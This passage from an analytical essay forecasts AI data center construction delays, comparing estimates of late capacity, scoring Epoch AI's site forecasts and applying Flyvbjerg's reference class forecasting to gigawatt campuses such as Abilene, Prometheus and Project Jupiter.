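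The total delay also depends on how often investors stop to check, because each check adds another wait in this model. In Edelman and Ho's own illustration, investors expand in tenfold steps. The trillion-dollar cluster is then fewer than two steps away, and the same calculation gives a delay of about 1.7 years instead of 4.9.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) offers a partial test. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders then supplied or committed nearly $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. About $35 billion was for computing systems built on Google's TPU chips and $15 billion was for five data centers. The lenders released the chip money in about 16 stages, but each stage depended on the delivery of racks, not on revenue from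 earlier racks. So investors will finance overlapping expansions on this scale, at least with guarantees. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, guaranteed most of the chip loans, and Google partly guaranteed the data center rent. Nobody has yet tested whether lenders would do the same for a $300 billion expansion, the size at which Edelman and Ho expect the longest waits.

Edelman and Ho list other reasons they may be wrong. Better benchmarks might let investors predict returns without waiting for deployment, developers can start on permits before they have funding, and a government determined to build could shorten the work. On the other hand, they did not count the time needed to train enough construction and factory workers, which could make it take longer. They are confident about the direction of the effect but much less confident about its size.

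Their starting growth factor of 2.2 has been too low so far. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. With a factor of 3, the accumulating version of their calculation gives 2032 instead of 2035, and the simple version gives 2031.

The argument also concerns a company's whole compute stock. Edelman and Ho expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two even if the stock grew more slowly, because companies could devote a larger share of it to training. Applying the delay to the largest training run from 2025 onward would therefore overstate the delay's early effect.

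### Several sites at once

The formulas so far treat compute as one stream of deliveries, but in practice several companies build very large sites at the same time. A site opens only when its slowest line of work is done, and among competing sites of similar size, the first to open sets the date of the record for the largest cluster.

In June 2026 Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July and Meta's Prometheus site to reach 1 million in October. It expected OpenAI's Abilene site and a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach about 1 million each in November, and Microsoft's Wisconsin site to reach about 890,000 in February 2027. If Colossus 2 had slipped by a year and Prometheus had kept to its date, the first site would have reached 1 million H100-equivalents only three months late.

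The record is much less safe if the same problem can delay every site. Suppose five sites of equal size have the same opening date, and each has a 40 percent chance of being late. If their delays are independent, the chance that all five are late is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. If a single shared cause determines whether all five are late, that chance is 40 percent.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a shared problem that delays every site. If that problem doesn't occur, each site has a 25 percent chance of a local delay. Each site is still late 40 percent of the time, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

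| | Independent delays | Some shared, some local | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one site is late | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average number of late sites | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one is late | 92% | 81% | 40% |
| Chance that all five are late | 1% | 20% | 40% |

In the middle column, the chance that all five sites are late is almost exactly the chance of the shared problem, because five simultaneous local delays are rare enough to add less than a tenth of a percentage point. A forecaster projecting the record can therefore largely ignore local delays and concentrate on how likely a shared one is. If each late site is six months late, the average delay to the record is about two days when the sites' delays are independent and 2.4 months when they have one shared cause.

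The expected shortfall in the total compute stock is the same in every column, because on average two of the five sites are late in each. A shared cause only makes extreme outcomes more likely. For example, Anthropic's five data centers will have a total of 1,428 megawatts of IT power. If each had a 40 percent chance of being late, about 570 megawatts would be late on average, whether or not the delays shared a cause. With one shared cause, there would be a 40 percent chance that all 1,428 megawatts were late.

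Those five sites also show how delays can be partly shared. Four companies lead the projects or share in them with Fluidstack, which will rent the data centers and supply their capacity to Anthropic. The sites have separate permits, construction crews and power connections, so a storm or a local lawsuit would probably delay only one. But Fluidstack is the tenant at all of them, so a problem with its finances or with the supply of chips could affect all five.

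OpenAI's Stargate project has a similar mix of risks across its seven US sites. Epoch AI reviewed their progress and expected financing and equipment to be hard to secure for all of them. Other obstacles were local, such as a ban on future data centers in Lordstown, Ohio, and opposition from residents near the Michigan site.

Some shared causes affect only part of the industry. A late generation of Nvidia chips would delay sites waiting for it, but not Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, which uses Amazon's own Trainium chips. A shortage of memory or electrical transformers would affect nearly everyone. Shared shortages are also the most likely source of recurring slips. A local dispute ends when the site opens, but a factory backlog that grows with each round of orders makes every later round take longer. The formula represents this lengthening as s.

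The share of sites running late isn't enough to distinguish these cases, since a 40 percent share is consistent with every column of the table. A forecaster also needs to know why each site was late and whether the same cause appears at the other sites.

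## Measuring how late AI data centers are running

A forecaster using the formulas for late deliveries needs to know what share of new capacity is late, and by how much. Several groups estimated the share in 2026, and most put it between 30 and 50 percent. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data center forecasts, argued that these estimates were badly wrong. The length of the delays is easier to measure at individual sites, where a forecaster can compare a dated prediction with later satellite images and company statements.

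### The share of projects running late

The most widely repeated estimate came from Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, on 24 February 2026. As Hiar reported in *Data center construction delays grow* (2026), Sightline counted 140 projects, with 16 gigawatts of demand, that developers planned to complete that year, and expected 30 to 50 percent of them to slip into 2027 or later. In 2025, 26 percent of projects slipped.

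Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives more of the underlying counts, with 5 gigawatts under construction worldwide and up to 11 showing no sign of construction. Sightline put typical build times at 12 to 18 months, so a site that had not started by late February would normally open between February and August 2027. At that pace, about 69 percent of the capacity would miss 2026, well above Sightline's own range. Either Sightline expected some developers to build much faster than usual, or a few very large projects made up most of the unstarted capacity. In the second case, the late share of gigawatts, which matters for compute, would be higher than the late share of projects.

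Sightline's test was also coarse, since it counts a site due in December 2026 as late if it opens in January 2027, but not a site due in January 2026 that opens that December. Sightline's database listed only nine cancellations, although Olivia Wang, who wrote the report, said that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead.

SynMax, a company that analyzes satellite images, made a separate estimate for the Financial Times. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), SynMax looked for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then checked them against permits, public statements and interviews. It concluded that about 40 percent of US sites due in 2026 risked missing their dates by more than three months.

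One of SynMax's examples shows how much a measured delay depends on which promise an analyst uses. Tom's Hardware describes a ten-building campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed six cleared plots, with visible building work on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. If the promise was ten buildings in 2026, the project is years late. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a review from the same month, reports that the developer, Vantage, gave late 2026 as the date for handing over only the first building. Epoch projected that the full campus would be finished at the end of 2028. Measured against Vantage's date, the delay is probably a matter of months. Oracle replied that the site was on time, which could even be true of the campus as a whole.

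Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) announced a third estimate on 28 April. It comes from a white paper written with Marex, a financial firm that trades commodities and funds the research program. The white paper calls inflated or postponed capacity "bragawatts" and argues that prices for copper, transformers and electrical steel reflect what companies have announced more than what they will deliver. The announcement doesn't give the number of sites or define "behind schedule", so the range is hard to compare with Sightline's or SynMax's estimates.

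The three estimates overlap, but this is weaker support than it seems, because they probably all start from much the same public announcements and would share any error in them.

Even an exact share would not tell a forecaster how much to deduct, because

average slip = share of capacity that is late × average delay of the late capacity

The average slip is 1.2 months if 40 percent is late by just over SynMax's three-month threshold, and 4.8 months if the same 40 percent is a year late.

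### What counts as planned capacity

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, disputes the claim, repeated by many news sites by June 2026, that half of the US capacity due that year would be late or canceled. It traces the claim to a Bloomberg article of 1 April that used Sightline's data. It reports that over the previous six months SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1 percent for sites that large North American cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for leased sites.

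Their main objection is to the denominator, the total that Sightline measures late projects against. They argue that it leaves out most real construction. Bloomberg's article had about 12 gigawatts due in the United States in 2026, of which 5 were under construction. SemiAnalysis's satellite data showed more than 5 under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. (In February Sightline's 5 gigawatts had been a worldwide figure, so either nearly all of it was in the United States or the data had changed.)

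They also argue that the total includes projects that were never going to open in 2026. A developer can announce a site before it has financing, a grid study or any equipment on order. Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City, with 300 megawatts to open in 2026, but satellite images have since shown no physical progress. In Texas, requests to connect large users to the grid had reached 410 gigawatts by April 2026, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis places such early projects in 2028 or later. It considers a project much safer once the developer has at least two of land, a source of power and permits.

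Both objections can change the result greatly. As an illustration, the table starts from Sightline's worldwide figures and shows the result if three times as much capacity were actually under construction.

| Capacity counted as due in 2026 | Unstarted (GW) | Total (GW) | Unstarted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline's figures | 11 | 16 | 69% |
| Three times as much under construction | 11 | 26 | 42% |
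| Same, without the unstarted projects | 0 | 15 | 0% |

The last row does not mean that every site opens on time. It leaves only the delays at sites where construction has begun.

Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, includes speculative projects in its total but discounts them heavily. Its *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. Uptime expects developers to build half of them and half of those to reach their planned power, and concludes that 25 percent of the planned power will be used. This leaves out power used by campuses that open but stay smaller than planned, so on Uptime's own assumptions the share should be somewhat higher. Uptime also estimated how much capacity would ever arrive, whereas Sightline estimated how much would arrive in 2026.

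SemiAnalysis has a strong case about the denominator, but the small revisions to its forecast do not show that sites are on time. The earlier forecast already allowed for the delays SemiAnalysis had foreseen, and faster work at one site can offset a delay at another. The figures also stop at the end of 2026, so they would not change if a large campus slipped from 2027 to 2029. As evidence of accuracy, Knuhtsen and colleagues cite their prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026. In June, less than halfway through the year, that prediction could only be shown to match CoreWeave's own guidance. SemiAnalysis also competes with Sightline in selling data, so it gains if buyers distrust Sightline's figures.

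The best denominator depends on the projection being corrected. Forecasters who have added up every announced gigawatt should discount as heavily as Uptime does, but those who have counted only sites under construction have already excluded most speculative projects and need to know how late construction runs.

### Scoring a forecast for five sites

On 4 November 2025 Epoch AI named five US sites that it expected to pass 1 gigawatt of facility power in 2026, and gave a month for each. All five were already under construction. Epoch has since kept a timeline for each site, so readers can compare the forecast with what happened. Any delays found this way are relative to Epoch's own estimates, not the dates the companies promised.

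The timelines give IT power, which must be converted to facility power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others, unless there is better evidence about a particular site. One gigawatt of facility power is therefore about 833 megawatts of IT power at an Amazon site and about 714 at Colossus 2. The table uses 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 1.4 for Colossus 2, and Epoch's estimate of about 1.43 for Abilene. Slips are measured from the middle of the forecast month.

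| Site | Forecast | Reached 1 GW | IT power then | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 910 MW | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | 4 months |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026 | Not on current plans | – | – |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | July 2027 (projected) | 868 MW | 14 months |
| Abilene (Oracle for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 1 November 2026 (estimated) | 824 MW | 3½ months |

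Independent evidence supports New Carlisle's date. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the site at 626 megawatts of IT power in December 2025, well short of the threshold, and at 910 megawatts in March. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, which draws on Cleanview's own satellite analysis, also has the site passing 1 gigawatt in March.

Colossus 2 may have been less late than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 490 megawatts on 6 April, or 0.69 gigawatts of facility power, and its next entry is for 15 June. The site could have crossed the threshold at any time between those dates, so it was anywhere from a month and a half to four months late.

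Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that each building has 147 megawatts of facility power, which gives 0.88 gigawatts for six buildings and just over 1 gigawatt for seven. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates their dates by comparing their progress in March with that of an earlier building.

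Epoch had called Fayetteville borderline, and the site fell short in size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* shows it reaching 636 megawatts of IT power in June 2026 and growing no further. That is 0.76 gigawatts of facility power if the ratio of facility to IT power is 1.2, and 0.89 if it is 1.4. The March forecast was probably for the opening of the last two buildings, in which case they were also three months late. Two more buildings are going up on the campus, but Epoch does not know whether Microsoft will use them.

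Prometheus has by far the longest slip, and a change in what Epoch counts may explain about half of it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 Epoch stopped counting five ordinary data centers and a tent at the site, after an industry expert said they did not hold the AI chips Epoch had assumed. That cut the final capacity by about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 180 megawatts at the site's present efficiency. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projects 676 megawatts for the end of November 2026, which converts to 0.81 gigawatts of facility power, and Epoch AI's ranking from late that month has the same figure. If the 180 megawatts were added back, Prometheus would pass 1 gigawatt at about that time, six and a half months late instead of fourteen. With a conversion ratio of 1.4, the site would pass 1 gigawatt in January 2027 even without the excluded buildings.

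Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At the top of that range, Fayetteville would have 1.07 gigawatts of facility power and would have passed the threshold in June. At the bottom, New Carlisle would have had only 0.78 gigawatts in March. The estimates for Colossus 2 and Abilene are firmer because the companies disclosed chip counts or delivered power. Epoch also expects 80 percent of its dates for record-setting sites to be within three months of the true date, and allows six months for other sites.

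New Carlisle's two-month slip could therefore be measurement error. But errors should make some sites look early, and none of the five did. If each site had an even chance of beating its forecast, independently of the others, all five would miss only one time in 32. All five forecasts came from one method, so a shared bias toward early dates is a more likely explanation than bad luck.

The three sites that Epoch lists as past 1 gigawatt were an average of 3.3 months late, but that average leaves out the two most delayed sites, Prometheus and Fayetteville. The median delay across all five sites is four months, at Colossus 2. The final dates for Prometheus and Fayetteville won't change this median, because both sites are already later than Colossus 2. The first site to reach 1 gigawatt was only two months late.

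Epoch made these forecasts two to eight months ahead. For the three sites that crossed, the remaining work took between 1.4 and 2.2 times as long as forecast. Three sites are too few to show whether slips grow in proportion to the time remaining, but Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin suggests that forecasts made further ahead slip by more. Epoch forecast its completion almost two years ahead, and within a year the date had slipped by seven to nine months. So four months is probably too small an allowance for a site due in 2029.

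The timelines also support SemiAnalysis's claim that Sightline undercounts construction. The five sites added about 3.1 gigawatts of facility power in 2026, more than half of the 5 gigawatts that Sightline found under construction worldwide in February.

### The work after the roof

Epoch's dates may have been early partly because it assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Building 16 at New Carlisle had its roof by 26 September 2025 and opened on 23 March 2026, at least 178 days later. Building 4 at Abilene also had its roof by that date and took at least 239 days. At Prometheus, one of the northern tents had a roof by October 2025 and is projected to open more than a year later.

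A lack of power delayed the Prometheus tents. At the end of August 2026, the northern tents looked complete, but each group of six was waiting for its own gas plant. Drone video from 19 August showed no turbines running at the plant closest to opening.

Meta built its own gas plants because a grid connection can take even longer. According to Cleanview, the wait in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking connection requests. Buyers of on-site power equipment also face long waits. Tom's Hardware reports that those who ordered jet-engine turbines in 2025 expected delivery between 2028 and 2030.

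Transformers are in short supply partly because small components are scarce. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for one manufacturer's tap-changer bushings, without which large transformers cannot be delivered. Several of the biggest equipment makers had sold their main product lines three to four years ahead. New factories will not help soon. For example, a plant that Hitachi Energy announced in September 2025 should open in 2028.

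Large cloud companies now allow for these waits by reserving transformers and switchgear while still planning a site, and buyers often pay in advance to hold their place in the queue. Shortages therefore affect newcomers with less capital the most, and these companies also tend to announce the most ambitious dates. Money helps less with a shortage of skilled workers. Construction executives told the Financial Times that sites lacked electricians and pipe fitters, who do much of the work once the roof is on.

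Local bans on data centers have so far had less effect than the attention they get suggests. By April 2026 at least 12 US states had bills to pause construction, and Sightline expected such measures to cause more delays and cancellations. But SemiAnalysis found that the four Indiana counties that had enacted a pause had no data centers. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban, and the state had less than 5 megawatts of data center capacity planned.

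Delays in one part of a project can also cause delays in another. Core Scientific, which was building data centers for CoreWeave in Denton, Texas, and elsewhere, planned to deliver 250 megawatts by the end of 2025. It blamed its delays on permits, weather and construction problems, and on Nvidia's changes to the GB200 servers, which forced a redesign of the building's infrastructure.

### New Jersey: a four-month target

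Nebius, which rents out AI computing power, is putting a 300-megawatt campus in New Jersey to serve Microsoft. The developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025, DataOne set targets for the campus that Knuhtsen and colleagues later compared with satellite images and company statements.

| Capacity | Target | Delivered | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 | About 3 months |
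| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| 100 MW | End of 2025 | Not by February 2026 | More than 2 months |

DataOne planned to build the first 50 megawatts in four months, using prefabricated parts. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added about two months. The shell then went up very quickly, but the mechanical and electrical work inside took far longer. In September an executive said the full 50-megawatt building was about to be delivered. Images from that month showed chillers for only half of that capacity going onto the roof, and the rest were still being installed in mid-December.

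The 50-megawatt phase slipped further than the 25-megawatt phase, which is consistent with each delay holding up the next phase, but two phases are weak evidence for a recurring slip. The length of the slip also depends as much on the target as on the construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the whole job at 10 to 11 months and still call that very fast by industry standards, so the site would have been early on an ordinary schedule.

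Power could cause a much longer delay at the later phases. Nebius and DataOne bought 400 megawatts of engines for a power plant that needs an air pollution permit. According to Cleanview, DataOne had repeatedly failed to get one by mid-2026. If it cannot get a permit for a "minor" source of pollution, it will need one for a "major" source, which would take years.

### New Mexico: three dates for one campus

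Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that will serve OpenAI, is large enough to matter to a forecast of the biggest clusters. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 1,750 megawatts of IT power and 5.1 million H100-equivalents, five times Abilene's computing capacity. Other accounts give its size as 2.2 gigawatts of facility power or 2.45 gigawatts of on-site generation.

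Under the public schedule, construction would start in late 2025 and operations in late 2026. The developers planned to power the site with two separate gas turbine plants and promised to keep each just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which it would need a major-source permit. State regulators calculated that one of the plants could emit up to 521 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, they ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July. The developers had not secured the turbines either, since according to the application the choice of models would depend on what was available to buy.

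Oracle withdrew the turbine applications on 27 April and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. That dealt with the turbine shortage and most of the pollution problem. But the fuel cells also run on gas, all of which has to come through one pipeline that has not been built. The contract called for the pipeline to be in service on 15 August 2026. In March the state's land office refused to let it cross state land. In April staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate pipelines, objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. The deadline for resolving that objection passed on 13 May, and on 15 May FERC began a full review, including a study of routes that avoid state land. The pipeline company has said in sworn filings that no workable alternative route exists.

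Oracle, Epoch and SemiAnalysis have since given very different dates, and the dates do not all describe the same event.

| Source | Date | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, June 2026 | First half of 2027 | Delivery to the customer |
| Epoch AI, July 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | Full planned capacity |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | 2029 | First power |

SemiAnalysis expects the campus to receive its first power after Epoch expects it to be finished, so their forecasts differ by more than the gap between the two dates. SemiAnalysis's date would put the campus at least two years behind the public schedule and at least 18 months behind Oracle's guidance.

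SemiAnalysis has the best-documented case, because it cites the filings that block the pipeline. Epoch gave the same date in April, before Oracle dropped the turbines and FERC opened its full review, so its date may not account for either. Oracle may know of a gas supply or a settlement that outsiders don't know about, but it also has reason to reassure investors. Construction progress gives little support to the earliest date, since Cleanview reported that no walls or steel had gone up by April 2026.

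If Epoch's date and SemiAnalysis's are equally likely, this campus's expected contribution to computing capacity at the end of 2028 is about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. That figure is reasonable to add to a national total, where errors at other sites will partly offset any error here. It is a poor prediction of the largest single site's capacity, because the campus will have nearly all of its 5.1 million H100-equivalents if one date is right and none if the other is.

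## Choosing comparison projects for data center schedules

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis estimated the New Mexico campus's schedule from its permits, pipeline and construction progress. A forecaster can also set those details aside and predict the schedule from how late similar projects finished. Planners call this reference class forecasting, and the similar projects are the reference class.

The hard part is deciding which past projects a gigawatt AI campus resembles. Solar farms have gone over budget by 1 percent on average and nuclear plants by 120 percent. A campus has something in common with both, because it consists largely of identical halls but often depends on a power supply that engineers design for that one site.

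### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people underestimate how long a task will take even when they have evidence that the estimate is unreasonable. A planner who adds up the time for each step of a project takes an "inside view", which tends to leave out unforeseen problems. An "outside view" starts from how long similar projects took, including the time they lost to such problems. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) credits the theory to Kahneman and Tversky's work of 1979 and to a 2003 paper by Dan Lovallo and Kahneman.

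Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, turned the theory into a planning method. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) traces its first practical use to work he did with the consultancy Cowi in 2004. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects similar to the new one.
2. Find out how far each one overran, and arrange the overruns from smallest to largest.
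3. Decide what risk of overrun is acceptable, read off the matching overrun, and add it to the new project's estimate.
4. Adjust for differences between the new project and the class, but only differences that the planner can document.

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) applies this to the construction cost of a railway. If investors will accept a 50 percent risk of going over budget, the planner has to raise the estimate by 40 percent. A lower risk requires a larger increase. The same steps work for a schedule. If a data center has a 24-month plan and half of the comparable sites took at least 20 percent longer than planned, the forecaster should expect an even chance that it will take about 29 months or more to open.

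The adjustment in the last step can make the forecast too optimistic again, because the people who planned the late projects probably thought theirs were different too. A transformer already on site or an air permit already granted is a good reason to shorten the forecast, but management's confidence is a poor one.

Even the method's advocates describe the choice of class as "both art and science". They also concede in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent. This limit applies to AI sites because nobody had finished a 2-gigawatt AI campus by late 2026, so any class for such a campus consists of projects that differ from it in some important way.

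### Overruns by type of project

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares final cost with estimated cost for 11,011 projects of 23 types. The estimates date from the final investment decision, when the owner commits to build, and the comparison excludes inflation. The table gives the types closest to some part of an AI campus, along with dams and nuclear plants.

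| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

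These figures measure cost overruns, but a compute forecast needs schedule overruns, which can be very different. In *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, Friedemann quotes a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner that puts nuclear plants 120 percent over budget and 65 percent over schedule. A forecaster who used the cost figure for delays would nearly double the estimated schedule overrun.

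Boston University researchers compiled a separate dataset that does include schedules, covering 662 energy projects in 83 countries. The projects cost 40 percent more than planned on average and finished almost two years late, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025). The researchers put the cost overrun for nuclear plants at 102.5 percent, close to Flyvbjerg's figure. They also report that solar farms and transmission lines often finished early or under budget, so the same types of projects do well in both datasets.

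Averages can also mislead. In the book that Friedemann quotes, the 18 percent of IT projects with overruns above 50 percent went over by 447 percent on average. Those projects account for the whole 73 percent average overrun, and the other four-fifths came in slightly under budget on average. A planner who added 73 percent to every IT budget would add too much to most of them and far too little to those with large overruns. The second step of the method therefore requires the whole distribution.

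### Why repeated parts overrun less

*Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) attributes much of the difference between project types to modularity, which means building something large from many copies of a standard unit. A crew that has put up one wind turbine can use the experience on the next. The owner can sell electricity from part of a wind farm before the rest is finished, while a dam that is 95 percent complete produces nothing. Repetition also shortens the job, which leaves less time for an unexpected event to interrupt it.

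Flyvbjerg's example of a modular building is Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, which Tesla divided into 21 blocks. Tesla began construction in late 2014, and the first finished portion was making batteries by the third quarter of 2015. By the formal opening in July 2016, Tesla had completed only three blocks. Flyvbjerg estimates that a conventional factory of that size and cost would take five to seven years to start operating.

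In the 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues put solar, wind, transmission and pipelines into a group that they call "modular natives", and everything else into a second group. The modular group went over budget by 12 percent on average, and the other group by 54 percent. The groups also differed in how quickly large overruns became rare. The authors fitted a Pareto distribution to the projects that went over budget. In a Pareto distribution, the share of projects above a given ratio x of final to estimated cost falls in proportion to

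1 ÷ x^α

Doubling x cuts the share of projects above it to about a sixth in the modular group (α = 2.63) but only to about half in the other group (α = 0.97). When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. A sample's average then depends on whether it includes an extreme case, and it tends to rise as the sample grows. If data center delays followed such a distribution, the average slip would be a poor guide, and forecasters would do better to use the chance of a slip longer than, say, a year.

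### Problems with the data

The test of modularity is weaker than it looks from the statistics. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no way to measure how modular a project type is, so they ranked the 23 types by average overrun, saw that the best performers looked modular, and labeled the top four as modular natives. Because they chose that group by its overruns, it would have had lower overruns than the rest whether or not modularity mattered. They put pipelines, with a 14 percent overrun, in the modular group and roads, with 15 percent, in the other.

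The comparison also depends on the mix of projects in each group. Pipelines account for 71 percent of the modular group, so its average is weak evidence about solar or wind farms. IT accounts for more than half of the other group, and leaving it out of the published table lowers that group's average overrun from 54 percent to 33 percent. Modular projects still have smaller overruns, but the gap narrows from 42 percentage points to 21.

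The paper also acknowledges that its sample includes only projects with reliable written records. Organizations that keep such records are probably better managed than average, so typical overruns may be worse. It calls for other researchers to repeat the test on different data before anyone fully accepts the theory. It also lists data centers among the modular natives for which data is still needed, so it classifies them without evidence of how they have performed.

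For AI campuses, the most serious problem may be which estimate overruns are measured from. When the developer of an Oracle campus in Michigan announced the project in 2025, it put the cost at $7 billion. When it secured financing in April 2026, the cost was $16 billion, and Tolomia (2026) reports that the developer did not explain the difference. Flyvbjerg's method would probably start from the later estimate, so the increase would not count as an overrun. Similarly, a forecaster who adds a typical schedule overrun to a date announced before the project has financing or permits leaves out any delays that occur before the owner commits to build.

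### Two ways to classify an AI campus

The expected cost overrun of an AI campus depends on which row of Flyvbjerg's table a forecaster uses: 1 percent for solar farms, 18 percent for fossil-fuel power plants, 58 percent for buildings or 73 percent for IT projects. An AI campus has elements of all four, and a forecaster cannot determine from the statistics alone which comparison to use.

The argument for comparing data centers with modular projects is that their halls are similar units built repeatedly. Flyvbjerg lists server farms with wind and solar farms as projects that owners can expand by adding copies. The Abilene campus, for example, has eight similar buildings that open one at a time, so one late building delays an eighth of the capacity. Builders also seem to be getting faster with practice. In SynMax's satellite data, the median time from first structure to opening fell by five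 months in 2025.

The best-known fast build is xAI's first Colossus cluster, in Memphis, where about 100,000 chips were running after 122 days. Once a hall has power and cooling, installing racks is repetitive work that several crews can do at once. But xAI also avoided two of the slowest jobs by moving into an empty factory instead of building a new one, and by using mobile gas generators while it waited for more grid power. Its next site, Colossus 2, crossed 1 gigawatt later than Epoch had forecast. A reference class also consists of overruns, so the 122 days would have to be compared with the planned build time. If xAI had promised to finish in 100 days, Colossus would count as 22 percent late.

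The other possible class is the megaproject, a very large project designed for one place. The consultancy magazine ThinkSet argues that the largest data centers resemble infrastructure more than ordinary commercial buildings, because their substations, backup generators and other electrical systems can be as costly and complex as everything else. The halls are also less independent than Tesla's factory blocks. *Delay Claims in Data Centre Construction*, by the construction law firm Fenwick Elliott, describes electricians, pipe fitters and network installers working in the same rooms, so a late handover by one trade holds up the others.

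New designs reduce the benefit of repetition, because a crew that has fitted out a hall for one generation of chips may face different racks and cooling in the next. Flyvbjerg warns against starting construction before the design is final, and changes to Nvidia's servers forced redesigns at Core Scientific's sites after construction had started. Some developers, such as DataOne in New Jersey, have no previous US experience.

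Size may add to the risk. Day, writing for Air Quality News, quotes a co-author of the Boston University study who found a significantly higher risk of cost overruns in energy projects above 1,561 megawatts. For a data center campus, that threshold applies most directly to its own generators, such as the 2,450 megawatts planned for Project Jupiter in New Mexico.

Jupiter also shows how little a modular design helps when one component is missing. Its fuel cells are small, repeatable units, but they all depend on one unbuilt pipeline. Pipelines are among the safer projects in Flyvbjerg's data, but this one fell behind before construction began because it lacked permits. Cost overruns measured from the investment decision would probably not reflect that delay.

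### Records of data centers

The obvious comparison class is finished data centers. Two companies that sell scheduling software have published figures. In Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom*, Atif Ansar, who teaches at Oxford and co-founded Foresight Works, says that nine out of ten data centers finish late and that the average delay is 34 percent, or about eight months on a two-year project. nPlan's *The Data Center Delivery Problem* reports that 60 percent of projects slip by more than three months and that 88 percent face delays before builders have laid the foundations.

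Neither company gives the number of data centers behind its figures. nPlan refers to 750,000 past project schedules, apparently for projects of every kind. Neither company defines the original schedule, so the figures may mix early announcements with firm construction plans. Both companies also sell ways to reduce delays. Ansar has written papers with Flyvbjerg and led the white paper behind the Oxford Smith School's estimate of how many AI data centers are late, so he is not an independent check on the other estimates.

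Ansar told Fierce Network that the main cause of the delays is overoptimistic estimates, and that shortages of power and equipment matter less because builders know the waiting times in advance. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) calls the grid connection perhaps the most acute bottleneck. The two positions are compatible if developers know about the wait and still promise dates that ignore it. In that case, past overruns are a good guide to future delays as long as developers stay optimistic, but would overstate them if developers began to plan for the full wait.

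Past data centers can also become a poor match for new ones. SynMax warns that forecasts using build times from before 2025 now give completion dates that are too late. Its medians leave out the fastest builds and the most extreme delays, which a forecaster needs to estimate the tails. Government supercomputers have better public records of promised and actual dates, but they are far smaller than the new campuses.

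### Treating the building and the power supply separately

A forecaster can compare a site's data halls with modular projects and its power supply with megaprojects. The site opens when the later of the two is ready.

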